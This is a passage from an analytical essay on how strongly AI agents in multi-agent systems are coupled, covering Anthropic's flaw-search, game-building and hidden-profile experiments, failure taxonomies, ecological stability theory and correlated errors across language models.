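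That works out to about 100,000 tokens per flaw with the forum and 310,000 without it, but the two groups searched different code. Anthropic had directed the separate agents to each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere and made roughly half of their finds outside the core. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The number of flaws each group found also reflects its budget, since the coordinating agents used four times as many tokens and were still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

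The two methods found 12 of the same flaws, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that they largely complement each other. However, the separate agents found only 21 flaws in total, so the coordinating agents also found more than half of those. Of the flaws that only one method found, 254 came from the coordinating agents and nine from the separate agents.

For judging how strongly the agents were coupled, the nature of the task matters more than the score. The forum let every agent read every other agent's messages, but if one agent overlooked a flaw, the flaws that others had found were still real. The forum mainly affected where and how agents looked, as they built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. The total was a sum of nearly separate contributions, and its steady growth is the kind of regularity that lets an operator forecast the overall result. One link was strong,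 because a systematic error by the single agent that judged the submissions could have distorted the whole count.

### A game whose parts had to fit together

Anthropic also gave groups of agents a task with many more dependencies. Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The groups ranged from 10 to 80 agents, which shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tested five models and recorded what fraction of the agents' pull requests (proposed changes to the main version of the code) were merged.

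The second measure was code sharing. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. Anthropic averages this over files, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, because the file it mostly wrote gets most of the weight.

Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but they often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and closed few. The merged fraction also fell steeply as these groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though sharing was still low in absolute terms.

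A high merge rate can come from agents working together well or from agents hardly working together. In the second case, the parts of a game still depend on each other, even though the system looks nearly decomposable because each agent works in its own files and has few links to the others. If one agent writes the combat system and another writes the inventory, the two must agree on what a weapon is. Version-control software detects a conflict when two agents change the same lines, but it can miss a disagreement between two files, so avoiding shared files can hide a dependence without removing it.

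The quality of the games does not show how often this happened. All of them were bad, with inscrutable interfaces and a pace no human could follow. Anthropic attributes these flaws to the models' poor taste and need for human direction, problems that would have spoiled even a well-integrated game.

Specifying how the agents should organise themselves made little difference to the results compared with simply telling them to form teams. One prompt assigned the types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. Another named one agent as chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. These were only instructions, and every agent could still use the whole repository. In *Artificial Organisations*, by contrast, the developer removed the Critic's access to the sources. The game experiment is evidence against relying on an organisation chart written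 into a prompt, but it did not test whether enforced boundaries, such as separate repositories with a fixed interface between them, would have done better.

### How many failures arise between agents

If dividing work among agents kept their links weak, we might expect most failures to arise inside single agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined where failures arise in seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts analysed 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, to build a taxonomy of 14 types of failure called MAST. OpenAI's o1 model then helped apply the taxonomy to 1,642 traces.

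System design problems, such as poor specifications, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3%, and inadequate checking of results made up the other 23.5%.

The middle figure includes 13.2 percentage points for mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its own actions, which can happen to an agent working alone. Without them, about 19% of the failures arise between agents. Many failures of checking also involve a link, because one agent accepts another's faulty result. Counting all of those raises the share to about 43%. The links therefore account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the failures, depending on how many of the checking failures are counted.

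*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark of how well agents track what other agents know and intend, cites the taxonomy as evidence that coordination, rather than model capability, is the bottleneck. The share of failures in each category doesn't establish that, because a failure's category is a poor guide to what would have prevented it. A more capable model might have asked for the missing information or noticed the faulty result. The traces also came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in Anthropic's game experiment, newer models coordinated very differently under the same prompts.

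Shares of failures also leave out successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, draws only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer, which suits its purpose of tracing how failures develop. But agents may ignore each other's messages just as often in discussions that end in a right answer. If so, ignored messages are a weak explanation of failure, and finding this out would require data on successful discussions too.

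A system's arrangement may still affect how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents forecast a market's outcome under different arrangements. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a pipeline, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability without checking what earlier agents had supplied. Agents that had to reach a consensus anchored on the midpoint. The paper concludes that it appears feasible to predict the likely type of failure from a system's specification. One case of each kind makes this plausible, but many more are needed to estimate how often such predictions would be right.

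### Comparing architectures on the spread of errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested five agent architectures on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models, the most capable of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each architecture had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so the main difference was which agents could communicate with each other.

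| Architecture | Who exchanges messages | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | No one; an aggregator joins the results without checking them | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents with each other | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | The orchestrator with each agent | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
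| Hybrid | The orchestrator with each agent, and some agents with each other | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The independent agents, which had no links with each other, solved the fewest tasks. Without links, one agent can't mislead another, but the agents also can't catch each other's mistakes before they reach the final result.

The figure of 17.2 is a trace-level factor, which Kim and colleagues explain as an estimate of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause. It can't be a ratio of task failure rates, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, and even a system that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The independent agents failed 63%, which is 1.18 times as often as the single agent. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. It is hard to see what the trace-level factor means for independent agents, since Kim and colleagues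 recorded no coordination failures among them.

When the analysis controlled for other features of the architectures, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance, either by itself or in combination with the number of tools. It did have a significant effect in combination with the single-agent baseline. The better a single agent did on a task, the less favourable the link between a high factor and performance became. These results are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues gave each of the five architectures one value for all benchmarks. With only five values, it is hard to separate the effect of errors from the effects of overhead or duplicated work.

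Agents working alone left out relevant context in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. Centralised systems did so in 8.3%, because the orchestrator combined different agents' findings. But the rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8% in centralised systems, 3.2% in decentralised ones and 12.4% in hybrids. Adding links between agents to an orchestrated system seems to have caused more errors than it prevented.

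A hub that checks for errors can make a group of agents fail less often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a bound for agents that work on separate parts of a task, make errors independently, and fail as a group if one error survives. Under these conditions, if three agents each have a 10% chance of error, the group fails 27% of the time without a check. If a hub catches three quarters of the errors, the group fails about 7% of the time, less often than each agent alone.

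In this model, the amplification factor without a check can never exceed the number of agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares its result with the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from Kim and colleagues, but their main comparison used at most four agents. Both of their factors exceed four, so they must measure something different. The model's factor also favors the single agent, because it divides the group's failure rate on the whole task by one agent's failure rate on one part. An equally accurate agent doing all three parts alone would also fail 27% of the time.

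The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements of agents on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They inserted factual errors into one agent's input or into the input all the agents shared. Averaged over the six arrangements, errors in one agent's input reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on which of three Qwen models the agents used. Errors in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

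On this task, the links between agents passed on only a small part of a local error, judging by the final answer. The shared error reached every agent without crossing those links, but the arrangement of the agents still affected how much accuracy fell. With Qwen2.5-14B, the larger of two mid-sized models, errors in the shared input reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

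### Task, interface and model

The task determines how much its parts depend on each other before anyone designs a system to do it. In the financial benchmark used by Kim and colleagues, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations. Centralised teams solved 63% of these tasks, compared with 35% for single agents. In a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and all four multi-agent architectures did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Part of the loss came from the fixed token budget, because each message left fewer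 tokens for planning.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview took part in both of Anthropic's experiments, with much the same forum and virtual machines. In the flaw search, the agents could work side by side because a flaw missed by one agent didn't harm the others' work. In the game, the same models had tasks that depended on one another, and they responded by avoiding shared files. An interface can only move such dependencies, for example into a specification that every team must follow or into an orchestrator that must reconcile the results.

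An interface can determine which effects pass between agents, and in what form. Software can close a route completely, as it did for the Critic without access to sources, but the results of Kim and colleagues show that closing every route between agents has a downside. Written roles are much weaker interfaces because they leave all the routes open. Agents can also create links that no one designed, as they did in Anthropic's experiments on shared job queues and conflicting goals.

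The model determines how agents use the freedom that the task and the interface leave them. When Anthropic changed the model but kept the same prompts and repository, the agents went from colliding in shared files to avoiding them. Then, with Sonnet 5, they shared files with fewer conflicts. A company that upgrades its model may therefore change the coupling between its teams without changing the diagram, and an estimate of ε from before the upgrade would then no longer be reliable.

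A test of near-decomposability must compare coupling within teams with coupling between them, and none of these experiments did. The method of Yu and colleagues could be adapted to do this. They ran each question twice under matched conditions, once with an inserted error and once without, and measured how the agents' inputs and outputs changed. An operator could alter one team's output in the same way and record how much changes inside that team and how much elsewhere. The result would hold for that task, interface and model, and for disturbances similar to the one tried.

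## Why few or weak links can still produce strong dependence

Watson and Pollack, two computer scientists, argued in 2005 that an operator can't soundly infer how strongly teams are coupled from a diagram of who communicates with whom. An operator may still prefer the diagram, because altering one team's output and tracing the effects takes work. The diagram shows where immediate effects can occur, but how far a change travels depends on how each part responds. A module can respond strongly to a small change in another module even when few links connect them. Weak links raise a different problem when they are so numerous that their effects add up.

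### Four genes in two modules

Watson and Pollack's example is a network of four genes, each either high (strongly expressed) or low. Genes 1 and 2 form one module, and genes 3 and 4 form the other. Every gene affects itself and its partner with a strength of 4, and each gene in the other module with a strength of 1. At each step, a gene's chance of being high is the share of its incoming strength that comes from currently high genes. If only gene 2 is high, gene 1 receives 4 of its 10 units from a high gene, so its chance of being high at the next step is 40%.

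Watson and Pollack define the stability of a module's state as the probability that none of its genes changes at the next step. For genes 1 and 2, it depends on the other module as follows:

| Genes 1 and 2 | Genes 3 and 4 both low | One low, one high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| One low, one high | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Both high | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A module's most stable state always has both genes low or both genes high, because when the two differ, each pulls the other away from its present state. Which of these two states is more stable depends on the other module. Genes 1 and 2 are most stable when both are low if genes 3 and 4 are both low, and when both are high if genes 3 and 4 are both high.

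To measure this kind of dependence, Watson and Pollack count how many of a module's states are best for at least one state of the rest of the system. If the count is one, the module is separable, because we can find its best state without looking outside it. If every state could be best, studying the module alone doesn't narrow the choice. They call anything in between modular interdependency. In the example, the count is two out of four, so we can rule out two states by studying the module alone, but we can't choose between the other two.

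Watson and Pollack also apply the measure to a combination lock that Simon used as an example. The lock has ten dials with a hundred positions each, and a defect makes each dial click when it reaches its correct position. A thief can therefore set the dials one at a time, in about 500 trials on average. In their version, several positions on each dial click, but only one of them opens the lock. The clicks still rule out most positions, but the thief must then try combinations of the remaining ones.

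Software written by teams of agents can have the same structure. Suppose ten teams each produce two versions of a component, and both versions pass the team's own tests. If only one combination of versions works as a whole, there are 1,024 combinations to search, even though the teams may only need to agree on a file format.

### How strong the dependence is

The gene network is a clear example, but counting the possible best states doesn't show how much better the best state is. If we weaken the links between the modules from 1 to 0.1, the best state of genes 1 and 2 still reverses when genes 3 and 4 change, so the count is still two. But when genes 1 and 2 are high and the others stay low, the stability of genes 1 and 2 rises from 0.64 to 0.95. They then have an even chance of staying unchanged for 14 steps, whereas with the original links they would probably change within two.

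The count measures how much someone can work out about a team's best choice by studying that team alone. It can't replace a measurement of coupling, because it is also two when every link has a strength of 4, which leaves the diagram with no modules.

A weak link can decide the outcome here because nothing within a module favors both low over both high, or the reverse. Many choices that agents make are similar. For example, a team may have no reason to prefer one date format to another, so a single message from outside can decide which one it uses, and a wrong message can break everything that reads the dates. If the team has strong reasons for its choice, such as a test that only one option passes, the same message would probably change nothing.

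Once two modules have settled on states that don't match, small changes may not repair the mismatch. Watson and Pollack score a version of the network by how well its parts agree. The network scores 12 when all four genes are low or all four are high. It scores 8 when both genes in one module are low and both in the other are high. Changing any one gene from there lowers the score to 6, so a process that accepts only improvements gets stuck. They report that methods based on single mutations take time that grows exponentially with the number of genes. Exchanging whole modules that have already adapted can succeed much faster, under certain conditions. By analogy, if two teams of agents have adopted incompatible formats, converting one agent at a time may break a working team before it fixes the connection between the teams.

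Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated what happens when designers divide a system incorrectly. If they put too much into each module, improvement is slow and may stop at an inferior design. If they divide the system too finely, an improvement in one module disturbs the others, and the design can keep changing without getting better. Ethiraj and Levinthal found the second mistake more harmful. They quote an account of Intel's Itanium chip, whose designers worked in separate groups on separate modules. Slight changes that sped up slow signals in one module disrupted the timing of other modules, whose engineers then had to rework their designs.

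### Simon's answer

Simon could accept most of this. He described the interactions between subsystems as "weak, but not negligible", and his second proposition allows each subsystem to depend on the aggregate behavior of the others in the long run. Watson and Pollack acknowledge this, and they argue against the common assumption that modules must be nearly independent.

Their network satisfies the second proposition in one respect. The effect of genes 3 and 4 on the first module depends only on how many of them are high. An observer who knows that number can calculate the stability of every state of the first module.

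An outcome can be unpredictable even when it depends only on an aggregate. Once all four genes are low or all four are high, nothing can change, so the network eventually ends up in one of those states. Suppose it starts with genes 1 and 2 high and the others low. The expected share of high genes is 50% at every later step. This forecast is exactly right as an average over many runs, but each run ends at 0% or 100%, with equal probability. An auditor of one deployment, who sees only one run, would learn little from the average.

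A commentary on Simon's essay suggests treating complex systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable, because the links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear. This fits Watson and Pollack's network, where we can narrow down a module's best state in isolation but can't determine it.

### When many weak links add up

Simon defined ε as an upper limit on the strength of each link between subsystems, which doesn't limit the number of links. Suppose 200 agents work in teams of five, and each agent averages what it hears from everyone, giving a weight of 0.044 to itself and to each teammate, and 0.004 to each outsider. A teammate then has eleven times as much influence as an outsider, but the 195 outsiders together have 78% of the weight. The gap between two teams' averages shrinks to a fifth of its size in one round, so there is no period in which each team changes mostly independently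 of the others. The Simon-Ando theorem still holds, because it applies when ε shrinks while the number of parts stays fixed, but 0.004 is not small enough for a system of this size.

In 1972, the theoretical ecologist Robert May found a condition for when a large network of interacting species returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance. As *Population Structure Plays a Key Role in Community Stability* explains, May's approach avoids having to specify the details of every interaction by treating them as random. The condition for stability is

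σ √(SC) < d.

Here S is the number of parts, C is the share of pairs that interact, and σ is the standard deviation of link strengths. Each part's self-correction, d, is how quickly it would return to equilibrium on its own.

Suppose σ is 0.2, a tenth of the pairs interact, and d is 1. With 100 parts, the left side is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63, so the system is stable. With 400 parts, it is 0.2 × √40, or about 1.26, so the system is unstable, even though the links are no stronger and each part corrects itself as well as before. Stability is lost at about 250 parts, and the transition is sharp in large systems.

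The square root arises because the random effects partly cancel. In the network of 100, each part receives about ten effects, some positive and some negative. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so quadrupling the number of parts doubles it. To keep a network of 400 as stable as the network of 100, a designer would have to halve the strength of every link.

If the effects all have the same sign, they don't cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of links. If every link had a strength of +0.2, the system would become unstable at about 50 parts instead of 250. Agents that become more confident when they hear that others are confident would be closer to this case than to May's.

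### What the condition assumes

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists the condition's assumptions: every pair of species interacts with the same probability, the link strengths come from one distribution with a mean of zero, and every species has the same self-correction. The condition describes only small disturbances near an equilibrium. If a system fails it, disturbances grow at first, but the condition doesn't determine whether the system then collapses, oscillates or settles somewhere else.

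Real networks are not random in this way. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* found that the theory can't predict the stability of real ecosystems, which have many weak links and a few strong ones. The effects within a pair of species are also correlated, since a predator gains from its prey while the prey loses. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) showed that such predator-prey pairs are stabilising, whereas competition and mutual benefit are destabilising. Among AI agents, a reviewer that becomes stricter as a programmer becomes careless might have a similar stabilising effect. Two agents that keep praising each other's plans would resemble species that benefit each other.

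These corrections mostly move the limit on complexity rather than refute it. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) concludes from the extensions of May's work that too much complexity still promotes instability among randomly interacting species. But Allesina and Tang also found that predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and stay stable if the pairs are tightly coupled, so size alone doesn't determine whether a network is stable.

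How strongly agents depend on one another depends largely on whether each link weakens as the system grows. An agent that averages the opinions it hears divides a fixed amount of weight among them, so each new opinion reduces the weight of the others. May's condition assumes that links do not weaken in this way. An agent that acts on every warning posted to a forum fits that assumption better, because the hundredth warning may interrupt it as much as the first. An operator can test this by adding agents and measuring whether a single message still changes its readers' behaviour as much as before.

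### Arranging the links in modules

May suggested that his model communities would be more stable if their interactions formed blocks, which seems to favor dividing agents into teams. Later simulations by other ecologists showed the opposite effect. In *Modularity and stability in ecological communities* (2016), Grilli, Rogers and Allesina then worked out when modules help. They compared networks of 1,000 species in two modules with random networks that had the same link strengths and overall link density. They measured stability by calculating how much self-correction each network would need.

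Modularity made the system moderately more stable when the modules were about the same size and the average effect of one species on another was negative. When the modules were equal in size but the average effect was zero or positive, modularity made no difference. With unequal modules, the benefit shrank or disappeared, and if the average effect was positive, modularity made the system less stable. When the networks also had the structure of a food web, the benefit was practically negligible. Networks with links mostly between modules were often much less stable than random networks.

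The number of links per part explains much of this. Suppose we cut the unstable network of 400 parts into four separate groups of 100. If we keep only the links within each group, the left side of May's condition falls from 1.26 to 0.63, and each group is stable. If we also replace each part's lost links with new ones inside its group, 40% of the pairs there interact, and the value is 1.26 again. Grilli and colleagues' comparison resembles the second case, because they moved links without removing any.

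Splitting a network into modules of unequal size can concentrate links in the larger module. In a network of 1,000 parts with a fifth of the pairs linked, each part has about 200 links. If we move all the links into two separate, equally dense modules of 250 and 750 parts, each part of the larger module has about 240. If the effects are all positive, the larger module needs about 20% more self-correction than the original network to stay stable.

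A company that divides its agents into teams may therefore gain less than the diagram suggests. Reducing messages between teams should help if the total number of messages falls, but agents may write more to their own teams instead. Grilli and colleagues conclude that one can't tell how a network's structure affects stability without estimates of the link strengths.

### One private fact against a shared opinion

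For language-model agents, a link's strength also depends on the content of the messages sent over it. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a hidden-profile task from social psychology. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing and buying property. The evidence all the agents shared supported the wrong option, but individual agents also had information the others lacked, which should have settled the choice in favor of the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

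Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached a correct majority in about 85% of them, and groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts came close to 100%, so the difficulty was in combining the facts. Four agents voting independently at random would reach a correct majority 31% of the time, more often than some of the groups did.

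The decisive message in such a task may be only one sentence long. Counting messages would show a weak link, even though that sentence should make the whole group reverse its decision. A group that ignores the sentence is weakly coupled in practice, but it keeps the wrong decision.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found the same problem across 65 tasks and 15 older models. Groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases, against 80.7% for single agents with complete information. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The group can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

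To find out where the process fails, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17% to 98%. The agents could use the facts once they saw them, but failed to bring them up or ask for them. In a separate test on three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised accuracy only to 47%, so instructing agents to share worked much less well than having the software enforce it.

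Human groups have similar trouble. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups discuss shared facts much more than facts only one member knows, and that they solve hidden-profile tasks less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

### Why the majority opinion is the wrong aggregate

Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B, and every relevant fact counts equally. All four agents know the same three facts favouring A. Each agent also knows one fact favouring B that no other agent knows. Every agent therefore counts three facts for A and one for B, so all four vote for A. But together they know three facts for A and four for B, so B is the right choice.

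Now suppose that all four agents have the same fact favouring B. Each agent again counts three facts for A and one for B, and the vote is again unanimous. This time the group's total is also three to one, and A is right. Each agent's opinion and confidence are the same in both groups, so no majority, average or measure of spread calculated from those opinions can show which group is wrong.

A majority vote goes wrong here because it counts each shared fact once for every agent that knows it, but each private fact only once. The agents' current opinions also aren't enough to predict their next ones, because if the agents start listing their facts, the first group should switch to B and the second should not. The system therefore can't be aggregated in terms of votes.

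The agents themselves can make a related mistake when they see how many others have stated a fact. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) asked a model to make a decision using notes from a group discussion that recorded which agents had stated each fact. The model gave extra weight to facts with many names attached. When the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

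Favouring rare facts improved accuracy on one set of tasks but not on another. Imel and colleagues tested a rule that kept the facts stated by the fewest agents. On Li and colleagues' tasks, where the private facts are the useful ones, Qwen2.5-7B was 88% accurate with this rule and 42% accurate with facts chosen at random. On a new set of tasks that varied who held the useful facts, accuracy was about 64% with either method. Accuracy depended on the balance of evidence in the notes, whichever rule selected it.

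An auditor who sees only what agents say in public may also miss disagreement that they hide. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked agents for a private answer as well as a public one. In their model, a small correct minority can grow only if agents withhold disagreement less often than a critical rate, γ/(γ + a). Here γ is the net rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to the right answer, and a is the rate at which agents who go along with the majority in public also adopt its answer in private. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical rate is about 55%. A small correct minority can therefore grow in one group but not in another with the same public majority, if agents in the second withhold disagreement more often.

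In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, discussion generally helped less the further a group was above its critical rate, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. They recovered when hidden clues reached the shared evidence, which the model can't represent because it tracks only whether answers are right or wrong.

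On their own hidden-profile task, two other aggregates did better. The first was how often the facts the group had shared were enough to determine the answer, and the second was how often the group answered correctly when they were. Their product was roughly the group's accuracy. GPT-4o-mini groups scored higher on the first, and groups of reasoning models scored higher on the second. Calculating either one requires knowing which facts are decisive, which an experimenter knows in advance but an auditor of real work usually doesn't.

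Opinions can still predict a group's decision well, even if they are a poor guide to the right one. For most of the models Anthropic tested, a prediction that the right option would fail to win a majority would have been correct in 64% to 83% of episodes. For Mythos 5, the same prediction would have been wrong about 85% of the time. An operator who upgraded to Mythos 5 would get much better decisions but could no longer use past votes to predict what the group would do.

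## Coupling through shared models and shared surroundings

Most of the effects described so far travel in messages, so an operator could look for their routes on a diagram of who communicates with whom. Two kinds of joint behaviour don't appear on it. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices, even if they never communicate. Agents that share a server, market or codebase can affect each other through it without exchanging messages.

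*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between two reasons a group of agents may agree on a wrong answer. The agents may share a model, training or prompts, or each may move towards what the others seem to think. Cutting the links between agents can prevent that conformity, but it doesn't change the model they share.

### Agents that choose alike

When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on an early version of its game-building task, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code repository) named "mvp-game-loop". At least 35% of all pairs of agents therefore chose the same name. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built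 either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Since these agents were able to communicate, copying might explain some of the matches. It can't explain those in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), where people and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city, without conferring. When rewarded for giving a different answer from an unseen partner, people still matched 4% of the time, and copies of the same model matched 27% of the time. When rewarded for matching, people matched 31% of the time and the models 72%. The models responded to the incentive in both cases, but they were better at converging than at spreading out. When trying to differ, two copies may both conclude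 that an obscure city is the safest choice, and then name the same one.

A shared detail that is irrelevant to the task can also make agents act alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, had groups of four agents each decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The target was for a third of the agents to take part. Each prompt also contained a long numeric identifier. When each agent had its own random identifier, groups running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol came about as close to the target as agents deciding independently would. When all four agents had the same identifier, 91% of the groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected from independent choices. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 88% and 22%.

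Both models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number between 0 and 1 and took part when it was below a third. This rule gives choices that look random when each agent has its own identifier, but identical choices when all agents share one. The average participation rate stayed about the same, so an operator who monitored only that rate would not have noticed the difference. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced unanimity, but only to 61% for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini.

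### How much averaging can remove

Operators often hope that the mistakes of many agents will cancel out. How far they do depends on the correlation between them. Suppose N agents each estimate how long a job will take, each agent's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum contains N terms of σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

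σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

Adding agents shrinks only the second part. With 100 agents and r = 0.1, the bracketed sum equals 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109. About nine independent agents would give the same variance, since 1/0.109 is 9.2. No matter how many agents the operator adds, the variance never falls below that of 1/r, or ten, independent agents.

The general formula for this effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)r). It gives the following values:

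| Correlation r | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula also describes the participation game, where a group's loss was the squared difference between the share of agents that took part and the target of a third. If the agents take part a third of the time on average, the expected loss is the variance of that share, which is 0.222 for a single agent and 0.056 for four independent ones. Groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents with a shared identifier had a loss of 0.21, almost as high as the expected loss for a single agent. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.9.

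Correlated errors make the daily share of agents that err vary more, but don't change its average. If 100 agents each have a 10% chance of making a mistake on a given day, the expected share is 10%. The standard deviation of that share is 3 percentage points if they err independently, 10 points if the correlation r is 0.1, and about 25 points if r is 0.7. A forecast of the yearly error rate may still be good, but a forecast for tomorrow is hardly better than a forecast for one agent.

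### Why cutting links leaves the correlation in place

A common cause adds a term to the equation of the Simon-Ando theorem:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is a change that reaches every agent at once, such as a model update or a misleading sentence in a document they all read. Suppose we remove every link between the two teams in the earlier four-agent example, so that ε = 0, and then an update lowers each agent's confidence by 0.1. Both team averages fall by 0.1 in the same round, although neither team has heard from the other.

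Averaging doesn't reverse a shift in the common level, so repeated shifts can accumulate, as with the distorted messages described earlier. If all agents receive the same random change each round, typically of size 0.01, the common level drifts by about 0.1 over 100 rounds, however many agents there are. If 100 agents with equal influence each received an independent change of that size instead, their average would typically drift by only about 0.01 over the same 100 rounds.

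Two teams' averages can rise and fall together even when the teams are not strongly coupled. An observer might mistake this for strong coupling, but deliberately changing one team's output would show that the other team doesn't react. A system can therefore be nearly decomposable, or even have no links between teams, and still fail everywhere on the same day.

### How alike different models are

Copies of one model are the extreme case, but different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers over 350 models, tested on multiple-choice questions and a hiring task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed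 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

*Correlated Errors* covers models that are now old, but later measurements agree with it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting often failed to select the correct answer.

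Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Unanimous agreement was also weak evidence that the judges were right, because 9% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

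Some of this similarity seems to come from training. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of the same model before and after preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour some answers over others. In the Tulu 3 models, preference optimisation raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 at the smaller size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at the larger one. Contact between copies had little effect on their correlation. Llama agents had an error correlation of about 0.6 when they ran separately and about 0.7 in a market where each could see the current price. When Begin and colleagues increased the number of agents in the market from 5 to 40, the effective number of agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

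An average correlation between agents' errors can still understate the risk that all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents are each wrong on half of all tasks. On a quarter of the tasks all three are wrong, and on each of the other three quarters a different agent is the only one wrong. Any two of these agents have uncorrelated errors. Now suppose that on a quarter of the tasks no agent is wrong, and on each of the other three quarters a different pair is wrong. The pairwise correlations are again zero, but the three agents never all fail together.

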